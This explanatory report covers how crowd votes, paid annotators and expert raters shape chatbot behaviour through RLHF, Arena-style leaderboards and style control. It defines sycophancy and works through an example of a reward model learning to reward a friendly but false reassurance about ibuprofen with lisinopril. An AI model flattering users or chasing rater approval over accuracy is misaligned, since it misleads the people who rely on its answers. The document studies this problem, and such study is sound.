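# Mass user preference and expert judgment in shaping the behavior of deployed AI models

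## What are the two kinds of signal, and how do they reach a model?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so the companies behind these products train their models further on human judgments of their answers, and use such judgments again to choose between versions. Some of this evidence is mass preference, meaning the votes, ratings and habits of very many people, which show what those people like. The rest is expert judgment, the assessments of a few people whom a company chose for what they know. A preference signal is any record of which answer people liked.

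Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer runs to six paragraphs. It opens with sympathy, lists doses under bold headings, and falsely reassures the person that ibuprofen does not interfere with blood pressure medicine. Another answer says in two sentences that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist about an alternative. A pharmacist would probably notice the error and choose the short answer. The person with the headache cannot tell from the text that the reassurance is false, and may well prefer the longer, kinder answer. Neither choice is certain, since plenty of people like short answers and a hurried expert can miss a sentence. How often the two groups disagree is an empirical question.

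### The people who judge

Product users form the largest group. They see one answer to their own question, within their own conversation, and can rate it thumbs up or thumbs down. Sometimes the company shows them two answers and asks which is better. It can also track their behavior, such as whether they keep using the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists all three measures. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interest.) Only users know what they wanted, but they are badly placed to check facts they had to ask for, and a thumbs rating alone does not record what was right or wrong with the answer.

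Other judgments come from visitors to public voting sites. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. In the procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide may continue the conversation until one model seems better. The models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast after that do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A choice between two answers to the same prompt is called a pairwise vote. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) states that the site's ranking measures human preference and does not directly measure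 factual accuracy.

Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but it doesn't help voters check the answers, and the site doesn't require them to try. Voters also select themselves. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, while Arena now describes a wider public that includes students, developers and everyday users. A visitor testing models with a riddle has less at stake than a patient asking about a real prescription.

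AI companies pay annotators to judge models' answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They had to pass a test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful text. The test did not select them for knowledge of subjects such as medicine or law, so in that sense they belong to the crowd, along with product users and site voters. Anthropic also engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models in tests, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 documentation reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies.

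OpenAI's annotators mostly read prompts written by customers. They had detailed instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions, and OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. They could not see the circumstances behind a prompt. An annotator who receives the ibuprofen question does not know whether the person asking also has kidney disease, and so has to guess what a good answer would be.

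An expert, in the strict sense, is someone whom a company or researcher has screened for qualifications in the subject of the answer. A pharmacist judging the ibuprofen pair would qualify. So would the freelancers in Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026), who have software engineering backgrounds and compare code from two models for Anthropic's programming tool. They work through the data-labeling company Snorkel, follow written guidelines, and spend about an hour on each comparison. Some studies use the word more loosely. To check their site's votes, Chiang and colleagues gave the same prompts and answers to "experts" who were graduate students at Berkeley, hid the models' names, and told them to verify facts with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes. These students differed from ordinary visitors largely in the instructions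 they received and the time they spent.

Real experts also have blind spots, and outside their field they are ordinary members of the crowd. A pharmacist can verify a drug interaction but may not know whether a frightened patient will read past the first line of the answer.

The smallest group works inside the company. Before a launch, OpenAI has experienced model designers talk at length with the new version, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". They assess whether the model seems helpful and respectful, and whether its conduct fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls them experts, but their expertise is in model behavior rather than a subject such as pharmacology, so "in-house testers" is a clearer name. They can notice a manner that persists across many conversations, which a person rating one answer would miss. However, they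 cannot see how the public will use the model, and their impressions are hard to compare with a percentage.

### Who judges, and how they judge

Who gives a judgment and what form it takes are separate choices, though they are easy to conflate. Experts and crowds can each give either a quick vote or a detailed assessment.

| | One overall choice | A score on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | A site visitor votes for one of two answers | A paid annotator marks whether an answer gives harmful advice |
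| Expert | A software engineer picks the better of two pieces of code | A pharmacist checks whether an answer names the drug interaction |

A rubric is a written list of criteria that judges use to score an answer one criterion at a time. OpenAI's annotators used something close to one when they evaluated InstructGPT. Besides rating each output's overall quality from 1 to 7, they answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, invented information, or denigrated a protected group. Arena instead asks the public which of two answers is better, because people need no training to make that comparison and Chiang and colleagues thought it difficult to hold a large and changing group to a consistent rubric.

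A rubric also lets others apply an expert's knowledge. If a pharmacist writes the criterion "warns that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril", an annotator with no medical training can mark the long answer as failing it. So can an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. But a rubric may not penalize an answer for a cold tone or for an error that the rubric's author did not foresee.

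Instructions can change the result even when the judges stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If the ibuprofen pair had appeared in both rounds, the same annotator could have defended opposite choices. A gap between a crowd's votes and an expert's rubric scores may therefore come from the judges' knowledge, the form of the question or the instructions. To isolate the effect of one, a comparison must hold the other two fixed.

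### Three routes to deployed behavior

Human judgments affect the model the public uses in three ways. A company can train a model on them, use them to choose among finished candidate models, or weigh them when deciding whether to release a version.

The first route is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a reward built from human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in three steps.

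1. Annotators wrote model answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how people would rate it.
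3. The model from the first step then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model treats the gap between two numbers as a prediction about a choice. If two answers to the same prompt receive rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

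If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the annotator will choose either one is 50%. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance for the higher-scoring answer is about 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is about 88%. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. For a prediction of 88%, the penalty is about 0.13 if the annotator agrees and about 2.1 if the annotator chooses the other answer, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections. If the annotator picked the long ibuprofen answer, the correction raises the reward for answers like it, but the label does not show whether the annotator chose it for its sympathy, its headings or its false reassurance.

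A chatbot that chased this number without restraint could drift into text that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model of the first step. On average over prompts, training pushed up the quantity

r − β · log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_start is the probability under the earlier model, and β sets how strongly the penalty pulls back. A variant added a further term that kept the model in practice at predicting ordinary text.

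By the third step, no person is reading the answers. Training is guided by a score learned from the judgments of a few dozen annotators, applied to prompts they never saw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting behavior also reflects the preferences of the researchers who wrote the annotators' instructions and the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the prompts.

A company can also combine several rewards in the same training run. OpenAI describes a set of signals that covers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users, and it notes that their relative weights shape the outcome. Suppose a correctness signal puts the short ibuprofen answer 2 points ahead, while a signal based on users' thumbs puts the long one 1 point ahead. With equal weights, the short answer wins by a point. If the company triples the weight on thumbs, the long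 answer wins by a point, even though the ratings are the same. Expert judgment also enters as a weighted signal, for example as scores against a rubric.

The second route uses people's responses to help choose among candidates without changing them. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the product and compares the two groups' behavior and ratings. Each user normally sees only one version, so users don't have to compare the short ibuprofen answer with the long one. The company learns only which group gave more thumbs-up or came back more often. Business Insider also calls the freelance engineers' work an "A/B test", but the engineers see both outputs and choose one, so it is a pairwise comparison.

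Public sites serve the same purpose from outside the company. Arena's policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets developers enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels. Each variant stays on the site until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then reports the results to the developer privately. It also shares conversation data from these trials to help developers improve their models, so developers can use data gathered for a comparison in training.

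On the third route, someone has to approve or reject a whole version of the model. The evidence comes in forms that can't be directly compared. At OpenAI it includes test scores, in-house impressions, safety checks and a small A/B test. No formula sets how much a percentage of thumbs-up ratings should count against a tester's unease, so whoever signs off has to weigh them, whether or not they write the weights down.

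### From votes to a score

To choose among candidates on the strength of votes, a developer needs one number per model. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns many pairwise votes into such numbers. It has the same form as the reward model's prediction, except that the score belongs to a whole model and not to a single answer. On the scale that Arena made familiar, if model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then

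P(A wins a vote against B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

If model A leads by 100 points, dividing the lead by 400 gives 0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. The probability that model A wins a vote is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64%, leaving ties aside. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so 1,100 against 1,000 predicts the same result as 1,500 against 1,400.

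*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives a different conversion, 56% for a 100-point lead, because it uses e instead of 10 in the formula. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, specifies base 10.

A computer finds the ratings that would have made the recorded votes most probable. Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight because players improve and decline. Arena switched to the current method at the end of 2023, explaining that the order of votes need not matter because most language models stay fixed once released and the site has the full voting history. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The method can also predict the results of contests that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should beat C 76% of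 the time. This assumes that all three models can be placed on a single scale from weaker to stronger.

This calculation discards the reasons for a vote, so a vote for the long ibuprofen answer counts the same whether the voter admired the layout, trusted the content or skipped to the end. Analysts can recover some of this information afterward with style control, a regression that estimates how much length and formatting contribute to votes and lets analysts compare models with those effects removed. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the site's leaderboards, includes an extension for style control. The regression can use only measured features, and whether an answer was true is seldom measured.

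The basic vote also doesn't record how strong a preference is. A voter who barely prefers one greeting to another adds one win, and so does a voter who has just spotted a dangerous error. Chiang and colleagues point out that their method could accept degrees of preference.

The score also merges the votes of people who disagree. A 64% win rate could mean that every voter leans slightly toward model A, or that 64 voters in 100 always choose A while the other 36 always choose B. The rating is the same in both cases, though they call for different products. Reward models have a similar difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues had a single annotator label most comparisons to save money, so they had no second opinion on those pairs. They also doubted that the average preference was always the right target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group. The basic rating formula doesn't account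 for how well informed voters are, so a pharmacist's vote on the ibuprofen pair counts the same as the vote of the person with the headache.

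## How often do crowds and experts choose differently?

Counting every vote equally does little harm if informed and uninformed voters usually pick the same answer. An early check of Arena's votes, reported by Chiang and colleagues in 2024, suggested that they do. Site visitors agreed with expert raters on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 79% in one set and 90% in another. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. Later work with more data gives less reason to trust crowds, but it also found that experts disagreed with each other far more often than in the 2024 check.

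### An early check on Arena's votes

The researchers randomly sampled 160 battles (Arena's term for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo ranked first at the time, and both opponents ranked well below it. The experts were the Berkeley graduate students described earlier, so the study mainly tests whether careful readers with a search engine vote differently from casual ones. It doesn't show how a physician would have judged the medical answers.

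Visitors' agreement with experts should be compared with experts' agreement with each other, because many prompts have no correct answer. If someone asks for a poem, two competent judges can choose differently without either making a mistake. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of comparisons, and a visitor agrees with one of them on 78%. The visitor is almost as close to that expert as the other expert is. Of the 22% of comparisons on which they disagree, only the 2 percentage points beyond the experts' own disagreement count against the visitor.

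| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Visitors and expert 1 | Visitors and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

In the battles with Llama-2-13B, visitors agreed with the experts 12 to 17 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. In the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, visitors agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did. Chiang and colleagues reported an overall gap of 5 to 10 points and attributed most of it to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They attributed most disagreement between experts to prompts without a correct answer.

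These percentages overstate how closely the visitors' judgment matched the experts', because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Visitors preferred it to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and expert 1 did in 89.4%. Leaving ties aside, two people who favored GPT-4-Turbo at those rates but otherwise chose at random would agree on about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). Visitors and expert 1 agreed on 72.8%. In the other three pairings of visitors with an expert, agreement exceeded this kind of baseline by roughly 5 to 12 points. Both groups clearly thought GPT-4-Turbo was the stronger model, but there is much less evidence that they objected to the same answers.

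Both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but the experts did so more often. On Arena's rating scale, the crowd's 81.2% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' 89.4% to a lead of about 370.

### The same answers before two groups

A stricter test needs several judgments from each group on every comparison, and few datasets have them. PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, has only one participant per conversation. HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, gives combined scores without recording who gave them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found suitable data in MultiPref (Miranda et al., 2024), which contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two ordinary paid annotators and two screened subject experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

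With two judges per group, there is often no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, including cases where one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Analyzing the whole dataset therefore requires a rule for settling splits, and the choice of rule can determine the result. Jha avoided this by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two annotators.

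The experts' label differed from the annotators' on 23.6% of these comparisons, or about 680. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of the full set, or about 265. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie and the other did not.

Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because it covers only comparisons that split neither group, which are probably easier. Other ways of handling splits give rates from 2.5% to 29.8%, but neither extreme is a good estimate. The low figure comes from treating every split as a tie, which means dividing the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 comparisons. The high figure comes from a rule that awards a split to answer A if either judge chose A, and otherwise to answer B, so it assigns a clear verdict even though the judges disagreed.

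The groups differed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close. Jha sorted the comparisons into three bands by the size of that gap, and the labels differed on 48.1%, 50.3% and 51.4% of the comparisons in the three bands. (These rates are higher than 23.6% because they include comparisons that split a group.) A company would therefore still see this kind of disagreement if it tested only models that were far apart.

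Part of the 9.2% probably reflects disagreement that would also occur between two groups of experts, rather than annotators' mistakes. Measuring that part would require a second pair of experts on every comparison, and MultiPref has only one pair. The nearest substitute is Jha's analysis of MT-Bench, an older benchmark in which two non-crowd groups, the benchmark's creators and experts they recruited, judged some of the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, their labels differed 30.5% of the time and they named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The two datasets used different prompts and models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the similar reversal rates make it hard to attribute all of MultiPref's 9.2% to the annotators' lack of knowledge.

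One of the key assumptions Miranda and colleagues listed for MultiPref was that judges within a group do not vary. Experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so this assumption does not hold. A single expert's label is a sample of expert opinion, and another expert would often have given a different label.

### Why the rankings stayed the same

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by the experts' labels and then by the annotators', and the order was identical. The two groups' rankings also matched on MT-Bench. Jha measured the match with Kendall's τ, which takes the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Six models form 15 pairs, so τ is 1 when all 15 agree and 13/15, or 0.867, when two neighboring models are swapped.

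The ranking stayed the same because most of the disagreements canceled out. Replacing experts with annotators moved each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighboring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts, which has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, exceeds the gap between their win rates. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, models 4.3 points apart have about a 5% chance of swapping, while models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance. MultiPref's ranking contained one pair that close, and it happened not to swap.

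Jha then asked what would happen on a longer leaderboard that covered the same range of win rates. More models in the same range means smaller gaps, and each gap is another opportunity for a swap. If p is the chance that one neighboring pair swaps, the chance of at least one swap among K models is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
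|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | about 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | about 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | about 34% | 0.9997 |

The extrapolation in the last column is uncertain. Jha supports it by noting that the calculation gives 28.1% for six models, while resampling the actual comparisons gives 28.2%. But the calculation spaces the models evenly, 4.0 points apart, whereas the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about 60%. The closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, which already exceeds 28%. The match may therefore be partly a coincidence, and six models are too few to justify four decimal places. Jha acknowledges having only six models to check against and assuming that the shifts are independent and roughly normal. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the order of models is easier to disturb when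 they are closer together.

Public leaderboards rank many models with very similar scores. On November 22, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.24 million votes, and only 6 points separated fifth place from tenth. A 6-point lead predicts winning about 50.9% of votes, excluding ties, so a modest change in who votes could easily reorder models that close. On a list that long, some model would almost certainly move, but that is little evidence that the leader would change. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot has only one gap to consider. If its annotators put one version 10 points ahead, experts would probably choose the same one, but a lead of half a point would predict the experts' choice only slightly better than chance.

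### Labels that don't cancel

Averages can hide disagreements that matter for purposes other than ranking models. Suppose models A and B answer two medical questions. A's answer to the first is friendly but false, and B's is correct. On the second question, the reverse is true. If annotators prefer the friendly answer both times and pharmacists prefer the correct one, each group's votes rank the models as tied, even though the groups disagreed on both comparisons.

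A reward model trained on the annotators' choices would learn from each comparison separately, not from a model's win rate. Despite the tie in win rates, both examples would train it to reward friendly falsehoods. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but errors add up when one group consistently prefers a certain kind of answer. Jha did not train a reward model to test this and calls the consequence a conjecture, although it follows closely from how such training works.

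Jha did test another use of individual labels. Developers often check an LLM judge by counting how often it agrees with human labels, and the result depends on whose labels they use. Jha had three judges with openly available weights, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, compare a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, each judge agreed with the annotators' majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9 and 5.2 percentage points for the Qwen judges and 3.7 for the Gemma judge. The first Qwen judge matched the annotators on 53.8% of comparisons and the experts on 46.9%.

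Those numbers make the size of the lean look more certain than it is. Jha's main calculation, chosen in advance, covers all the pairs. It gave leads of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two judges the margin of error reached zero. Those two passed Jha's overall test partly on a second measure. An earlier run of one Qwen judge on half as many comparisons failed the preset test for a replication. Its lead was 3.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. All three judges lean the same way under both calculations, but three models from two companies can't represent LLM judges in general.

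Jha first attributed the judges' lean toward the crowd's choices to noise in their labels. If noise were diluting a real preference for those choices, more consistent judges should have leaned more, but they leaned less. The judge with the largest lean reversed its choice on 44.6% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 23.7% for the judge with the smallest lean. Jha withdrew the explanation and suggested, without testing it, that these models inherit the preferences of paid crowd annotators because companies train them largely on those preferences.

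Even a small change in presentation mattered more than the choice of human group. When Jha kept the prompt fixed and changed only the judge's reply format, the judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 pairs.

The older Arena study suggests the opposite. Chiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge their battles, and it agreed with the experts on 76% to 81% of them and with visitors on about 76%. Both findings can be right, because Chiang's experts had checked facts with a search engine and the two studies used different LLM judges and different answers. A claim that an LLM judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what kind of answer.

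### Trained and untrained readers of fiction

Judging fiction doesn't require specialist facts, such as which drugs interact, so it shows how far training alone can change a person's taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same task to 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs, most of them Master of Fine Arts (MFA) candidates, and 516 paid, college-educated readers from Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Both groups compared short excerpts in which human writers and AI models imitated famous authors, without knowing which were AI-generated. They chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style.

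The researchers produced the AI excerpts either by prompting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and examples, or by fine-tuning ChatGPT (training it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

The study reports odds ratios. On writing quality, trained readers' odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. Because choosing one excerpt means rejecting the other, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. Its square root is 0.36, so they chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The percentages below for prompted models come from this conversion, and those for fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates.

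| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, match to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, match to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

A company comparing prompted models with trained writers would conclude that the models wrote better if it asked general readers, and the opposite if it asked trained writers. After fine-tuning, both groups favored the AI, and the gap between them on quality narrowed from about 30 points to 12. The disagreement therefore depended on the texts as well as the readers. Trained readers, unlike general readers, penalized excerpts that software could identify as machine-written, and clichés explained part of that penalty. The study used models from 2024, so newer ones could produce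 a different gap.

The groups also gave different reasons for their choices. In a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 expert and 131 lay judges to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges wrote mostly about flow, clarity and organization, often praising a passage as easier to follow. Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning.

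General readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08 on the kappa (κ) scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for trained readers. As a group, they favored the AI too consistently for it to be noise, but knowing one reader's choice would hardly help predict another's. The average over hundreds of such readers can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what any one of them wants.

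The trained readers agreed with one another more, but that does not make them right. They had similar training, lived in the United States, and had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. Some of their agreement may reflect the conventions of American writing programs. A novelist choosing a tool has good reason to trust them over the crowd, but someone who wants an easy bedtime story may not.

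### Votes by profession and on harder questions

Writers judging fiction are an extreme case, since they were reading work by their peers. Scale, the data-labeling company, has looked for differences between professions in everyday use. Its contributors can use leading models for free through an internal chat application, which occasionally asks them to compare two answers. Scale ranks the models by these votes in a leaderboard called Showdown. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analyzed 108,176 of the comparisons from May 2024 to November 2025. A language model sorted the voters into 12 professions by the latest job title on their résumés.

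The researchers predicted votes from the models involved and from features of style, then tested whether adding the voter's profession improved the prediction. It improved the prediction, scoring 392.6 on a test where chance alone would give about 209. The score was 304.7 after the researchers also accounted for the topic of the prompt. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many battles, even a small difference would be significant. The test doesn't measure how much profession matters.

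In 32,535 battles over programming tasks, software engineers rated all four participating versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family higher than users in other professions did. The engineers may have noticed strengths in the code that others missed, and they may also have asked for different things.

Gu and colleagues found plenty of evidence for that second possibility. Engineers asked more about infrastructure and security, while other users asked more about AI models and spreadsheets. Half of legal professionals' questions about law were highly difficult, as were 61% of medical professionals' questions about medicine. Healthcare workers wrote 24% of the prompts on treating severe psychiatric disorders but under 3% of those on sleep and fatigue. Controlling for a broad topic such as "technology" does not remove these differences. Showdown compares the votes of people who saw different answers,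 whereas both groups in MultiPref judged the same ones. Job titles are also a loose measure of expertise, since they don't show who is good at the job.

The same problem affects Arena's Expert ranking, which uses ordinary pairwise votes rather than experts' grades, despite its name. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, the ranking counts only votes on the hardest prompts from expert users, but the paper describes no check on anyone's credentials. Arena describes the prompts as expert-level problems from real work. An earlier category, described in LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), worked similarly. A language model labeled more than a million prompts against seven criteria, such as specificity and domain knowledge, but visitors' votes still ranked the models.

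Restricting the prompts can change the results considerably. LMArena compared the general and Expert ratings of 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025, with style control. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,460 and 1,465 on the general ranking, but 1,545 and 1,440 on the Expert ranking. Grok therefore went from a negligible lead to losing about 65% of head-to-head votes. Several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o also scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts.

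"Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained a median of 15 points on the Expert ranking, while other models lost a median of 9. Extra reasoning is more useful on a difficult engineering problem than on a request for a birthday message, so this pattern could appear even if the same people voted in both rankings. Opus 4.5 was an exception, gaining 85 points without extended thinking and 52 with it.

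A change of subject can reorder models even when the ranking doesn't select for expertise. In Arena's rankings of November 22, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came first in creative writing and eighth in overall text, while Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth in creative writing and first in overall text. The Expert ranking is useful to a company that wants to know how its model handles demanding work. To find out whether experts judge that work differently from ordinary visitors, Arena would have to show both groups the same hard prompts and pairs of answers.

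## How much do length, formatting and tone move votes?

Length has the strongest link to votes of any style feature that Arena's researchers have measured. In their 2024 analysis, a typical advantage in length raised an answer's odds of winning by about 28% when the two models were otherwise equal. Headings, lists and bold text each raised the odds by only 2% or 3%. A warm tone also helps, but less than length. Researchers have seldom varied length at random, so it is harder to tell whether voters reward length itself or the extra content that usually comes with it.

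### How style control works

LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena in 2024, illustrated the problem with two imaginary models. Model A gives accurate but terse answers, while model B gives long, attractive answers that are weaker on substance. An ordinary Bradley–Terry rating combines substance and style into one number. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) presented a method for separating them that treats a difference in style almost like another competitor with its own score. The calculation has four steps.

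1. For every vote, count the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in each answer, along with its headings, lists and pieces of bold text.
2. Turn each count into a proportional difference between the two answers, (A − B) / (A + B), and rescale it so that the four features are comparable.
3. Find the model scores and style coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable.
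4. Rank the models by their scores alone, which compares them as if their answers had the same style.

For a single vote, the formula is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

where a and b are the two models' scores, each z is one of the four rescaled differences, and each γ is the coefficient that sets how much that difference counts. If the answers match on all four features, every z is zero and the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula remains.

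LMSYS used proportions because the same gap in length matters more between short answers. A 20-token gap is a proportional difference of only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Suppose the long ibuprofen answer has 400 tokens and the short one has 100. The proportional difference is 300/500, or 0.6. If the rescaling divides by 0.3, z is 2. LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249, so length adds 2 × 0.249, or 0.498, to the exponent. If the two models are equally strong and the answers have the same formatting, the long answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.498)), or about 62%.

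That advantage is worth about 87 points on Arena's rating scale. If the long-winded model wins 62% of such votes, it scores 87 points higher in an ordinary ranking, but the two models score the same under style control. If the votes split evenly, the terse model scores 87 points higher under style control, because it won half the votes despite its shorter answers.

The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of its answers' length because the same two models meet many times and the gap in length changes from prompt to prompt. If model A wins more often when it writes more, the regression attributes the difference to length, and it attributes wins that don't vary with length to the model itself. The separation is less reliable if a model also reasons better in the battles where it writes more.

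### Which models rose and fell in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different sets of features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so without length in the regression, lists appear to explain votes that length predicts better. Zilinskas and colleagues found a similar overlap on the French site Compar:IA. In one of their analyses, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and with 11.0% higher odds after they added length and measures of language.

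Even small coefficients can reorder models with similar scores. The table below gives the ranks of six models from 2024, all long superseded, before and after LMSYS controlled for length and formatting. Models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
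| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The models that fell the most were small, inexpensive ones that had tied with much larger models on the ordinary ranking. The top model kept its place. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its rank across all prompts did not change, and its rank on hard prompts improved by one place.

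Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, and from 16th to eighth when LMSYS controlled only for formatting. Its plain formatting therefore seems to be the main thing that lowered its rank, although the formatting-only regression also captures some of the effect of length, as the coefficients for lists show.

### Cheerful answers and neutral ones

In April 2025, LMArena's researchers extended the method to tone because newer models seemed to write more expressively. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emoji. The table compares the coefficients from the full regression with those from one without length and formatting.

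| Feature | Full regression | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
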